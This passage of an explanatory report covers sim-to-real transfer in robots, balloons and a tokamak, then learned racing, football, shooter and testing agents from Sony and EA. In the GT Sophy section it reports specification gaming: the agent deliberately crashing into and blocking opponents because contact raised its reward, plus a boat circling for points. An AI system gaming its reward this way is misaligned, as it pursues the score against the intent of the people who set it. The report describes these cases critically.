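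Contact between objects is particularly hard to simulate. The 26 visible pieces of a Rubik's cube press on one another, and a face cannot turn if an adjacent face is too far out of line. Real cubes tolerate a small misalignment, but the first simulated cube tolerated almost none, so OpenAI bevelled the edges of the simulated pieces.

The simulator tracked 338 exact numbers for positions and velocities, but on the real robot hand the policy received only noisy estimates of where the fingertips and the cube were and how far each face had turned. A cube with built-in sensors measured the face angles with an average error of 5.9°. Delays and slack in the motors also made the hand behave differently from the simulation. Parts wore out too, and OpenAI had to redesign a pulley in the wrist to make one tendon last three times as long.

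### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulator of the water tank underestimates the inflow, so the real level rises 0.1 percentage points more than predicted in each 3-minute step. Nobody would notice the error in a single step. But if the pump followed a schedule worked out in the simulator, the errors would add up, and a level that should have stayed at 50% would reach the 80% limit after 300 steps, or 15 hours.

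Feedback changes this. If the policy reads the level at every step and removes a tenth of any deviation, the deviation never exceeds 1 point, because at that size each correction cancels the new error. Other systems amplify deviations, as when a tall object balanced on a fingertip starts to lean. The table shows how the same one-step error of 0.1 builds up in each case:

| Existing deviation, at each step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
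|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Grows by 10% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 116 |

Feedback also has to be up to date. A policy that removed a fifth of the deviation at each step would hold the tank level within 0.5 points if its readings were current. With readings 30 minutes old, it would keep correcting deviations that had already disappeared, and the level would swing more and more widely.

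A deviation can also take a learned policy into states that were not in its training, where its next action may be worse than the last.

### Remedies and what they cost

System identification means measuring the machine and adjusting the simulator to match. OpenAI added the missing tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then tuned the simulator to minimise the difference in joint positions between the simulated and real fingers, which improved performance significantly. This takes expert work, and the measurements cover only conditions that someone has tried. For example, Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the engineers of Ace, the company's table-tennis robot, did not learn that they had overestimated air drag on very fast shots until stronger opponents began to hit harder smashes.

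Designers who use domain randomisation expect some errors in the simulator to remain. During training, they draw friction, weights, delays and other properties from ranges they hope include the real machine's values. Many properties have to fall within their ranges at once. If each of 20 independent properties has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. Designers therefore tend to want wide ranges, but very wide ranges make the task harder to learn.

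OpenAI automated the choice of ranges. Training began with a single simulated hand whose properties were set to their measured values. The program then repeatedly fixed one property at the edge of its range, drew the others at random and tested the policy. The range widened by a fixed amount if the average result was good enough and narrowed if it was poor. OpenAI also used random neural networks to disturb the simulation, to stand in for unmodelled physical effects.

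A slippery cube and a sticky one need different handling, so a policy without memory must use one compromise for both. OpenAI's policy had memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it adjusted to the particular hand and cube during a trial. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

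A privileged critic uses information that is available only in the simulator. In actor-critic training, only the actor has to run on the machine, so the critic can receive exact positions and speeds while the actor receives realistic, noisy measurements. If a cube starts to slip from a robot hand and falls a second later, a critic with the exact speeds can lower its estimate of future reward at the first slip, which gives the actor a clearer signal about which action caused the fall. The actor still has to detect the slip from its own sensors, and the critic cannot help if their readings contain no trace of it.

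OpenAI used this design for the hand. Sony took it from research on its racing agent GT Sophy, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Peter Dürr, who leads the Ace project, had not expected it to work on a physical robot.

Another option is to continue training on the machine itself. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, counted unsafe events while a robot arm learned to pick up a USB connector and insert it without pushing too hard or touching forbidden areas of a circuit board. A standard method that started from 50 human demonstrations averaged 56 unsafe events per three-hour session, about one every three minutes, and its final policies succeeded in 71% of attempts. Fine-tuning a policy that already worked in simulation would probably cause fewer unsafe events, because the arm would have less to learn.

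Choosing different inputs can cost much less than any of these. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, trained an arm to fit a wrench over a nut with 1 to 2 mm to spare. An existing method described the wrench's position relative to the robot. Liu and colleagues described it relative to the nut, so that the policy no longer had to learn the task separately for each place on the table. They trained both policies on the largest nut only:

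| Nut | Robot-based, simulation | Robot-based, real | Nut-based, simulation | Nut-based, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 83% | 30% | 93% | 94% |
| Middle | 60% | 37% | 98% | 92% |
| Smallest | 39% | 23% | 94% | 92% |

The robot-based policy's success rate on the largest nut fell by more than half on the real arm, while the nut-based policy's hardly changed. This was partly because Liu and colleagues had added so much noise to the simulation that the task was harder there than in reality.

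### The robot hand

An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. The learned policy only had to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top, which is an easier task than "solving a Rubik's cube" suggests.

OpenAI reported success rates of 60% for scrambles that needed 15 face turns and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Those figures came from ten attempts with the sensor-equipped cube, so the 20% represents two successes, and the true rate for the hardest scrambles could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. The hand did worse when it relied on camera images alone to track the faces.

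A success rate of 20% over 26 turns is about 94% per turn, counting the flips in between. The hand was fairly dependable at a single move, but it had to make dozens in a row, and one drop ended the attempt. A person could then put the cube back, so failure did little harm apart from wear on the hand.

### Balloons and plasma

Loon, an Alphabet subsidiary, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blew the right way. Bellemare and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020 how they trained a controller to keep a balloon within 50 km of a fixed point. Because real forecasts are often wrong, they used domain randomisation, adding random variations to the historical wind records in their simulator.

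In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller spent 79% of the time within range, compared with 72% for those using StationSeeker, Loon's existing hand-designed controller. No controller can hold a balloon in place when every available wind blows the same way, so some of the remaining 21% was probably unavoidable. Alphabet announced Loon's closure in January 2021, which ended the chance to collect a longer record.

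A tokamak, an experimental fusion device, uses magnetic coils to hold a hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) away from the walls of a ring-shaped vessel. Degrave and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center had trained policies to shape the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The policies set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The team trained them in a simulator that calculated the plasma's shape from the currents in the coils and in the plasma. The simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so the team trained the policies to avoid those conditions.

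On the real tokamak, a conventional controller started each discharge and handed over to the policy at a set time. The policies produced several known shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. In a 2023 follow-up study, Tracey and colleagues identified steady-state errors as a drawback of such policies compared with conventional feedback control. They cut the shape error by up to 65% in simulation, then confirmed the improvements on TCV.

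### Ace, the table-tennis robot

Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, hits the ball with a racket on an eight-jointed arm. It learned its strokes entirely in simulation, from situations based on recorded human play, and Sony put the policy on the robot without fine-tuning. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* describes a system of 12 sensors that tracks the ball and measures its spin. Nine of the sensors are cameras placed around the court, and the system measures spin by following the logo on the ball, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026).

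Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 cm before Ace responds and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, before an elite player does. A human therefore has to anticipate much of what Ace can observe. This speed advantage, like AlphaStar's bursts of actions, means that Ace's results do not show that it makes better decisions than its opponents.

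Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of its five matches against elite players in April 2025, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), which summarises the trial Sony published in *Nature*. The elite players had over ten years' experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average. Ace lost both its matches against professionals but won one game. One of the elite players who beat it found that it was weak against balls without spin, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*.

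Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of further matches between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Women's 195 | No | 100% |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | No | 75%, then 100% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | No | 0% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | No | 100% |
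| Kihara | Women's 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano | Women's 5 | Yes | 100% |

Sony concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professionals. The results against women support this much better than the results against men, and Ace played only a few matches against each opponent. All the players were also new to the robot, except Shiomi in her second session. She did worse in that session, but the two were only three weeks apart. Players found weaknesses in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so a stronger test would let professionals study recordings of Ace and practise against it.

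The simulator overestimated drag, so some shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Sony used data from matches to correct its models of the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, then retrained the policy in the corrected simulator. This gave Ace some of the benefit of fine-tuning without any random exploration by a fast robot arm. But Sony also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and shortened the delay in detecting the ball, so the improvement between 2025 and 2026 cannot be credited to better physics alone.

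The serves came from a separate program that searched for good ones in simulation, not from reinforcement learning. Engineers then tried them on the robot, where some failed. In the *Nature* trial, the search had assumed the same toss of the ball every time. Sony later varied the toss during the search, and far fewer serves failed on the robot. Players wore helmets, pads and glasses in the early years, and Sony removed some of this protection as the robot passed its safety certification.

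### Predicting failure during operation

A second network can monitor a policy and intervene when failure looks likely. For their wrench robot, Liu and colleagues trained such a network on 10,000 simulated attempts to estimate the chance that the current attempt would succeed. When the estimate fell too low, the arm lifted the wrench and tried again.

Over 150 attempts with three sizes of nut, the policy succeeded 139 times without retries and 148 times when a network decided when to retry. A simpler version that retried based only on elapsed time succeeded 145 times. It thus achieved six of the nine extra successes, although the network needed fewer retries and finished sooner. With the network, the arm retried in 2% to 14% of successful attempts, depending on the size of the nut. Some of those attempts might have failed without the retry, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates.

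These small gains matter when a robot has to repeat a task. If each insertion independently succeeds 92% of the time, the chance of completing 20 in a row is 19%. At 96%, the success rate for the smallest nut with the network, the chance is 44%.

Shithil and Liu report actual detection and false-alarm rates for their USB robot. Their network, SEVI, estimates both the risk of an unsafe event and how much relevant data supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or the support too weak, a recovery policy moves the arm somewhere safer. They tested SEVI in familiar conditions and then with extra objects and different cable layouts, and compared it with a network that estimates only risk and with an ensemble of several networks:

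| Predictor | Familiar: detected | Familiar: false alarms | Changed: detected | Changed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 58% | 19% | 51% | 35% |
| Ensemble | 82% | 25% | 43% | 15% |
| SEVI | 82% | 14% | 57% | 9% |

SEVI did best overall, but once the surroundings had changed, it missed 43% of unsafe attempts and raised fewer false alarms than before. A cautious predictor should be more likely to raise an alarm in unfamiliar conditions, but SEVI apparently became less likely to.

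An alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare failures are. If 10 of 1,000 attempts were unsafe, SEVI's rates in familiar conditions would produce about 8 correct alarms and 139 false ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable for an arm that loses a few seconds each time. Operators of a chemical plant would soon ignore such an alarm, or switch it off if it stopped production.

During training on the robot, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 56 for the standard method, and raised the final success rate from 71% to 83%. Shithil and Liu do not claim that it can prevent every violation, since both the predictor and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

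### What the successful transfers had in common

A good physics model helped in most of these cases. The equations for a tokamak's magnetic fields are well established, and Sony could measure a ball's flight precisely enough to correct its model. Loon's winds were much harder to predict, but years of records showed how they varied. The Rubik's cube, with its many rubbing surfaces, had the least accurate model of the four and the lowest success rate, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

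Feedback has to be fast relative to the process to correct small model errors before they build up. A plasma can escape in milliseconds, so TCV's policies acted every tenth of a millisecond. A balloon drifts for hours, so Loon's controller could safely take minutes over a decision. Feedback helps less when the effect of an action appears late, as in factory heating, and a controller at the ETA research factory in Germany also showed a gap between simulation and plant.

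Mistakes were also recoverable. A balloon could drift back into range, a mistake lost Ace one point, and the wrench robot could try again. TCV is a small research machine that can survive losing its plasma, but the same event in a much larger tokamak could damage the vessel.

Four published successes cannot show how much each of these features contributed, and researchers seldom publish policies that failed on the machine. For anyone deciding whether to attempt a transfer, the most important feature is probably that errors are recoverable, because engineers can then find the simulator's other faults by running the policy. Sony found its drag error by losing points, but few plants could find such an error with so little harm.

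## Learned opponents in commercial games, 2021 to 2026

An agent for a commercial video game can train in the same game that customers will play, so the sim-to-real gap mostly disappears. But the agent has to share a console's processor with the rest of the game, and keep working when the developer changes the game or a player does something odd. People also have to enjoy playing against it, which is hard to express as a reward. The fullest published accounts come from Sony, which built a racing driver called Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), and Electronic Arts (EA), which built a football goalkeeper and a soldier.

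### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation racing series by Polyphony Digital. The series is known for its detailed car physics. Its older computer-controlled drivers try to follow a set line at set speeds. Peter Wurman, who led the GT Sophy project at Sony AI, told GamesBeat that this made them predictable and much too slow for good players.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that raced in 2021. It chose a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake ten times a second. It received the shape of the track for roughly the next six seconds of driving, the state of its own car, and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars.

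GT Sophy's training algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) whose critic predicts 32 quantiles of the return from an action instead of only the average. Suppose a risky pass gains 10 points nine times in ten and otherwise causes a crash that loses 60. SAC's critic would learn the average, which is 3, while QR-SAC's would learn about 29 values near 10 and three near −60. Without the quantiles, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on the Lago Maggiore track. The policy still aims for the best average, so the benefit probably comes from a more accurate critic. QR-SAC also adds up several steps of actual rewards before it relies on an estimate.

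The discount factor was 0.9896, which at ten actions a second gives a horizon of just under 10 seconds. That is long enough for a corner or a pass, but not for the strategy of a whole race.

The reward combined eight terms, with different weights for each track:

| Term | What it scored |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, with nothing earned off course |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost against nearby cars |
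| Off course | Penalty for time off the track, larger at high speed |
| Wall | Penalty for time touching a wall, larger at high speed |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for sliding |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty that grew with the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Extra penalty on the fastest track for contact the agent had probably caused |

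With the progress term alone, the agent learned to follow a fast car instead of risking a pass. Adding the passing term fixed this. A car that moved from 10 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres ahead gained 15 metres' worth of reward, and lost it if the opponent passed it again. The agent therefore could not earn points by repeatedly swapping places, whereas the CoastRunners boat had earned them by circling.

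Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself may hit the human's car and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues added older agents and the game's built-in drivers to the training races. Agents trained against only the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while agents trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

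Some important situations rarely arose by chance, so the team set them up deliberately. For example, on a long straight, a car can follow closely behind another, where there is less air resistance, and use the extra speed to pass, but this might happen only a few times in a race. The team used simple PID controllers to keep the leading car on one side of the track, and the agent learned to pass on either side.

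GT Sophy learned from random samples of stored experience, and it gained and lost rare skills as the samples changed. If slipstream passes made up 1% of the stored steps, a batch of 1,024 would contain about 10 on average, but sometimes 5 and sometimes 15. The team therefore divided the stored experience into tables, one for each skill or set of scenarios, and took a fixed share of every batch from each table. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) reports that this made performance far more consistent.

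The game ran only on PlayStation 4 consoles and in real time. Sony AI eventually had access to more than 1,000 consoles, but a typical training run used 10 to 21, with up to 20 cars on each, so the team could test many ideas at once. They trained the solo-lap agent on the Maggiore track with 15 random seeds, and every run produced an agent faster than the best human. Most runs took about 10 days, and the slowest took 25. Such good evidence that training can be repeated is rare for agents of this size, though it covers only solo laps, not races.

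### Deliberate collisions and a rematch

On 2 July 2021, four GT Sophy cars were due to race against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. According to a later account by Sony AI, internal tests a week earlier showed the agent deliberately crashing into opponents and blocking aggressively. Polyphony's testers warned that it would be disqualified for this. Contact had presumably increased the agent's net reward in training, which would make this another case of specification gaming.

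The team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them within the week. But good conduct was still hard to define, because human stewards assign blame for a collision by watching a replay and considering the circumstances, while the agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. When the team tried to write more precise rules for blame, the policies became too aggressive, perhaps because they could exploit any contact that the rules excused. For the final races, the team penalised every collision and added further penalties for the worst kinds. Raising the penalty for all collisions instead made the agent timid on the fastest track, Circuit de la Sarthe.

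Human testers found a fault that races between agents had not revealed. Some agents moved aside when a person lunged at them from a safe distance, a move no computer opponent had made in training.

In July, GT Sophy beat a leading player's lap time on each of three tracks. It also won two of the three team races, but the humans won the event by 86 points to 70. Points depended on all eight finishing positions and counted double at Sarthe, where the agents handled traffic badly.

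The team then enlarged the networks and changed the training, the opponents, and some of the inputs and rewards. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won by 104 points to 52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one. The team had changed so much since July that the results cannot show which change mattered most.

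Faster reactions do not fully explain GT Sophy's lap times. The agent responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with a commonly quoted 200 to 250 for professional athletes. But when the team retrained it with an added 250-millisecond delay, it still set a superhuman lap on Maggiore. The team did not report the same test for races, where the agent also had exact data on cars behind it.

People could learn from the agent too. Valerio Gallo lost the Maggiore time trial to GT Sophy, with a lap of 114.466 seconds against its 114.249. He could watch a recording of GT Sophy's lap as he drove, and he later improved his time to 114.181 seconds.

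GT Sophy remained weak at strategy. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving enough room for its opponent to pass it back. It also tried to pass cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when a person might have waited. Its 10-second horizon may be part of the reason.

### From four cars to more than 500

Players could first race against GT Sophy in February 2023, in a limited-time Gran Turismo 7 event with four cars and four tracks. On 2 November 2023, version 2.0 became a permanent part of the PlayStation 5 game. According to Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7*, it could race 340 car models, 95% of the game's total, on nine tracks.

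The original method trained a policy for one car on one track. Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* that each car took about 10 days. Training 300 cars one after another would therefore take more than eight years. The team instead trained one policy for many cars and gave it a description of the car it was driving.

Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) reports that early versions of the multi-car agent drove much worse than a single-car agent. The team measured how strongly each of about 50 facts about a car affected the policy's actions. Drivetrain type was one of the most useful, while dry weight was a poor guide to how the car behaved in a race. Performance improved considerably when a separate part of the network processed these fixed facts before they were combined with the changing state of the race.

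Checking all 3,060 combinations of 340 cars and nine tracks for five minutes each would have taken 255 hours, so Sony automated the checks and ran them on more than 1,000 consoles in parallel. In some tests, GT Sophy started last and had to pass as many built-in drivers as it could. In others, it drove every car in a race of 20 identical cars. The engineers rejected policies that were too slow or collided too often, and Polyphony's experts played against the better ones. The release left out some cars because even the best policies could not drive them reliably.

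The tests also exposed a case of distribution shift. GT Sophy sometimes spun out and crashed when four or more cars were directly ahead, a situation that had been rare in training. With a deadline approaching, the team limited how many cars the agent took into account, so that a crowded track resembled those in its training. When a human's unexpected move caused trouble, the team also saved the state of the game and recreated the situation in training.

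In March 2025, Sony AI announced GT Sophy 2.1, which let players choose and tune the agent's cars (Sony AI, 2025). By then the agent supported well over 500 car models. Version 3.0 followed on 4 December 2025 in a $29.99 add-on, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*. Polyphony called its racing behaviour the most authentic so far, but Sony AI's history of the project includes no test results to support that.

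### What developers write by hand

EA began with characters already controlled by hand-written rules. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods and EA's attempts to improve them in EA SPORTS FC 25 and Battlefield 6.

A state machine gives a character a set of modes and rules for switching between them. A goalkeeper might adjust its position until an opponent shoots, then switch to making a save. A behaviour tree arranges decisions in branches, with simple tasks at the ends. A soldier might take cover and shoot if an enemy is visible, and otherwise walk to the next objective. The game plans the walk using a navigation mesh, a simplified map of the surfaces a character can move on.

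These methods need little computing power, and designers can see why a character acted as it did. But the goalkeeper in FC 25 had so many modes that developers found it hard to extend, and players could notice the sudden switches between them. Soldiers in Battlefield 6 followed their planned paths too rigidly and sometimes failed to react to their surroundings.

### A goalkeeper on a small budget

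EA trained a policy to decide only where the goalkeeper should stand and how quickly it should move there, and kept hand-written code for the rest of its behaviour. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports that a professional goalkeeper helped to design the reward. The agent earned points for saves and for covering the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and lost points for jerky movement. Without that penalty, it could have used its unlimited stamina to move constantly.

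EA allowed 200 microseconds (µs) for each decision, including the time to collect data from the game. At 60 frames a second, a frame lasts about 16,700 µs, so this was 1.2% of one frame. The network therefore had to be small, and it had about 300,000 parameters. The final policy took 170 µs on the weakest hardware tested.

Training had to fit into one night, because the game could change from day to day during development. Standard SAC initially took two to four days, while EA's version took about 12 hours. At the start of each stage, half of every batch came from recordings of the old goalkeeper. The program also reset its networks every 100,000 steps but kept the stored data, and it retrained them on that data before returning to the game. Resets help because a network can lose some of its ability to learn during long training.

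EA's descriptions of the time saved are not quite consistent. Going from four days to 12 hours is an 88% reduction, but the earlier paper gives a training time of 18 to 24 hours and describes the method as more than 50% faster. The later setup ran five copies of the game at once instead of four, which may explain some of the difference.

EA says the learned goalkeeper's save ratio is 10% higher than the old one's. The earlier paper gives more detail:

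| Test | Learned goalkeeper | Hand-written goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Automated shots saved | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Shots saved against an experienced player | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Goals conceded against that player | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| Designers' behaviour tests passed | 91.5% | 94.0% |

The save rate rose by 7.9 percentage points in the automated test and 5.9 points against the human, a relative increase of about 12% in both cases. The automated test is the stronger evidence because it used 2,000 shots and five separately trained agents. Only one person played the human matches, and even with 400 short games against each goalkeeper, the difference in goals could be luck. The learned goalkeeper did slightly worse on the designers' 344 tests, which they had written for the old one.

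### Corrections that undo earlier ones

Players will look for a type of attack that always beats the goalkeeper. When they find one, EA wants to correct the goalkeeper within about four hours. To do this, EA trains new networks on the situation where the goalkeeper failed, but takes half of each training batch from earlier experience. This takes 2 to 4 hours, depending on the exploit.

The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sestini and colleagues measured this in 2025 by correcting the goalkeeper for three difficult situations in turn. The table gives its success rate after each correction:

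| Situation | Before | After correction 1 | After correction 2 | After correction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training scenarios | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The corrections worked and did little harm to ordinary play. But the first almost eliminated the goalkeeper's few successes in situation 2, and the third lowered its success rate there by 11 percentage points. Across all four rows, the average success rate rose by 13 points with the second correction and only 0.4 with the third. Situation 3 was so hard that EA considered a 14% success rate close to the best possible. A studio that makes many such corrections over a game's lifetime would have to retest every old one, or occasionally retrain the agent from scratch.

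Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and adjusts its actions during play. In a 2024 research project, a predictive controller added to GT Sophy's policy could make the agent drive more conservatively after as few as 100 laps of extra data. A method that learned the adjustment by RL needed 80,000 laps, according to Sony AI.

### A soldier's movement in Battlefield 6

For Battlefield 6, EA used a learned policy to replace the part of the behaviour tree that moves a soldier towards a target. The policy was rewarded for getting closer and penalised for hitting obstacles. EA could run up to 240 agents at once in a version of the game without graphics, so it used PPO, which needs more data than SAC but less computing per step. Training took about two hours.

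Perception took more computing time than the policy itself. Agents commonly detect obstacles by sending out imaginary rays and measuring where they hit something. With 24 rays, this took about 27 µs. EA instead built a 50-by-50 map of the soldier's surroundings from data already in the game, which took 14 µs and gave similar results. However, the map does not represent floors above one another, moving obstacles or destruction, which are serious omissions for a shooter with destructible surroundings.

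EA tested whether the learned movement worked with the hand-written aiming and shooting by running 20 one-on-one duels in a test environment against the ordinary computer soldier. The soldier with learned movement won 11. This shows that the parts could work together, but it is very weak evidence about which soldier was better. A soldier exactly as good as its opponent would win at least 11 of 20 duels 41% of the time, and the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%. Sestini and colleagues compared paths and judged the learned movement more natural, but did not report ratings from players.

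### Which agents reached players

EA's FC 25 experiments led to a commercial release. EA (2026) confirms that learned goalkeeper positioning is part of the next game in the series, EA SPORTS FC 26, and EA's *FC26 Gameplay* page lists it as a feature. The status of the agents is therefore:

| Agent | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | The whole car, apart from a few settings | Limited release in February 2023, permanent since November 2023 |
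| EA goalkeeper | Positioning | Tested in FC 25, released in FC 26 |
| Battlefield 6 soldier | Movement | Experiment, with no claim of release |

Sony also has a version of GT Sophy that drives from camera images and motion sensors. It came first against 19 opponents in tests on three tracks, but Sony AI describes it as research, not a feature of the game.

Most of the figures for these agents come from the companies that made them. The 2021 races are easier to check because Sony published the full footage and *Nature* reviewed the paper. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the other tests, since researchers cannot connect an agent to the commercial versions of Gran Turismo, and EA used internal versions of its games.

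### Why studios use small learned parts

If a goalkeeper with learned positioning stands in the wrong place, developers can retrain its positioning without touching the code for dives and catches. They can keep hand-written behaviour that already works, test the learned part separately, and give it a fixed share of processing time. Designers also keep more control over how the game feels. A single learned policy for the whole character would be harder to correct, because retraining could affect all of its behaviour.

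Small learned parts also have drawbacks. The policy must learn alongside the hand-written code, so EA had to train the goalkeeper in the real game, which produced only about 120 samples a second, while faster research simulators produce thousands. Sestini and colleagues also say that nobody has solved how to train several learned parts together inside a hand-written system, or how to switch smoothly between them.

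GT Sophy is an exception, since one policy controls almost everything the car does. Racing probably suits this approach better than football or a shooter, because steering, braking and overtaking are hard to separate. Sony also had the resources for months of experiments on a thousand consoles, while EA wanted a developer to be able to retrain the goalkeeper overnight on one machine.

### Opponents that are too good

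An agent that beats every human is a success for a research team, but customers who lose every race to it may stop playing the game. The first public version of GT Sophy was so fast that Sony gave it slower cars to make it beatable. The Drive, relaying a GTPlanet report, quotes Wurman as saying the agent otherwise "wasn't really handicapped in any way".

For version 2.0 of GT Sophy, Sony deliberately reduced the agent's ability. Subramanian told GTPlanet that it sometimes lost control in a corner or turned too late, which made it seem more like a human driver. The team tried, for example, ignoring the agent's controls at random moments to force it to recover. Making an agent slower can go wrong. In one experiment, the team encouraged GT Sophy to control its tyre slip in different ways, and it learned to slow down by drifting and spinning in full circles as it moved along the track.

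EA's researchers soon trained a goalkeeper that made more saves than the old one, but its movements were too erratic to be believable or fun to play against. They decided that smooth movement mattered more than extra saves.

Neither Sony nor EA could write "fun" as a reward, so both relied on people to judge the results. Polyphony's experts told Sony when the agent's driving was unacceptable, and the engineers worked out which reward terms were probably responsible. EA's experienced player, who was not told which goalkeeper was in each game, said the new one was more realistic and enjoyable. That is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion. Neither company's papers report a blind trial with many players of different abilities, which would be a better test.

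## Learned agents that test games before release, 2023 to 2026

A studio has to find a game's faults before release and test again whenever the game changes. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) report in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games* that EA's shooter Battlefield V had 601 features to test. Testing them by hand would take about 500,000 hours, or 300 years of work for one person. EA does much of this testing with scripted bots, and has tried adding learned agents where the scripts work poorly.

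### Helicopters and zero gravity

EA's scripted bots, called AutoPlayers, follow objectives such as "move" or "defend", and hand-written code turns these into control inputs. That code worked poorly in two games. During the development of Battlefield 2042, even expert players found the helicopters hard to steer, and the developers kept changing how they flew. In parts of the 2023 version of Dead Space, the player floats in zero gravity, with inertia and no fixed floor.

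Gillberg and colleagues replaced only the movement code for these situations. Scripted code walked a bot to a helicopter, and a learned policy took over when the bot entered the pilot's seat. The policy earned reward for approaching each waypoint, facing it and staying close to the planned route, and lost reward for flying sideways or upside down. Its inputs were positions, speeds and height above the ground. It didn't use images because they would have been too slow to render for hundreds of helicopters, and a new texture could have disrupted the policy.

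The team worked in three training environments:

1. A prototype in Unity, a different game engine, had similar controls but only roughly similar flight. The team used it to choose the rewards, inputs and network while the real game was still unstable.
2. A test range in the game's own engine had the real helicopter and a flat level without textures or obstacles, so it ran faster.
3. The production environment was the full game, where the bots had to do their testing.

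Because Battlefield is a multiplayer game, one copy can hold many agents, and the team trained 250 at once on five servers. In Dead Space, which is single-player, the team could run only seven.

The team tried both PPO and SAC. SAC needed far fewer steps, but its results were less stable, and a failed run has to be repeated. If a SAC run took half as long as a PPO run but produced a usable policy only 40% of the time, the team would need 2.5 runs on average, and SAC would be slower overall. They preferred PPO. (EA later chose SAC for its football goalkeeper, which had to learn from much less data.)

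Gillberg and colleagues describe their largest "time sinks" but don't say how many hours each took. Most came from working on an unfinished game. They found it "virtually impossible" to train in the production code as it changed, and advise other studios to start from a stable copy and accept updates only once training works. Later changes to the game will almost certainly require retraining, and perhaps new rewards and inputs. The inputs also needed care, because every reward must relate to something the agent can observe. If an agent flying a helicopter loses points for hitting the ground but can't observe its height, the penalty looks random. Running the game faster than normal also broke the physics, and parked helicopters fell through the ground.

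Gillberg and colleagues showed that a learned policy can work inside an existing test system. They do not report how many bugs the policy found or how much more of each game it covered, so its value to the testers is hard to judge.

### Looking for several exploits in NHL 26

In ice hockey games, players look for exploits, ways of scoring that work far too often because the computer-controlled goalkeeper handles them badly. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find these exploits in a development version of EA SPORTS NHL 26. Their aim was close to specification gaming, which is usually a failure.

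The agent controlled one forward against the goalkeeper. It used the same sticks and buttons as a human player. So that a person could copy what it did, it acted only once every five frames and its stick movements were smoothed. It earned rewards for goals, and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the goal and taking promising shots.

Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents with ordinary RL, each from a different random seed, and found only two weaknesses in the game. Nine agents learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand from the right. Training took between 16 and 152 minutes per agent. Developers would probably have to fix both weaknesses before more runs revealed a third.

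Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and stops paying for strategies it already has:

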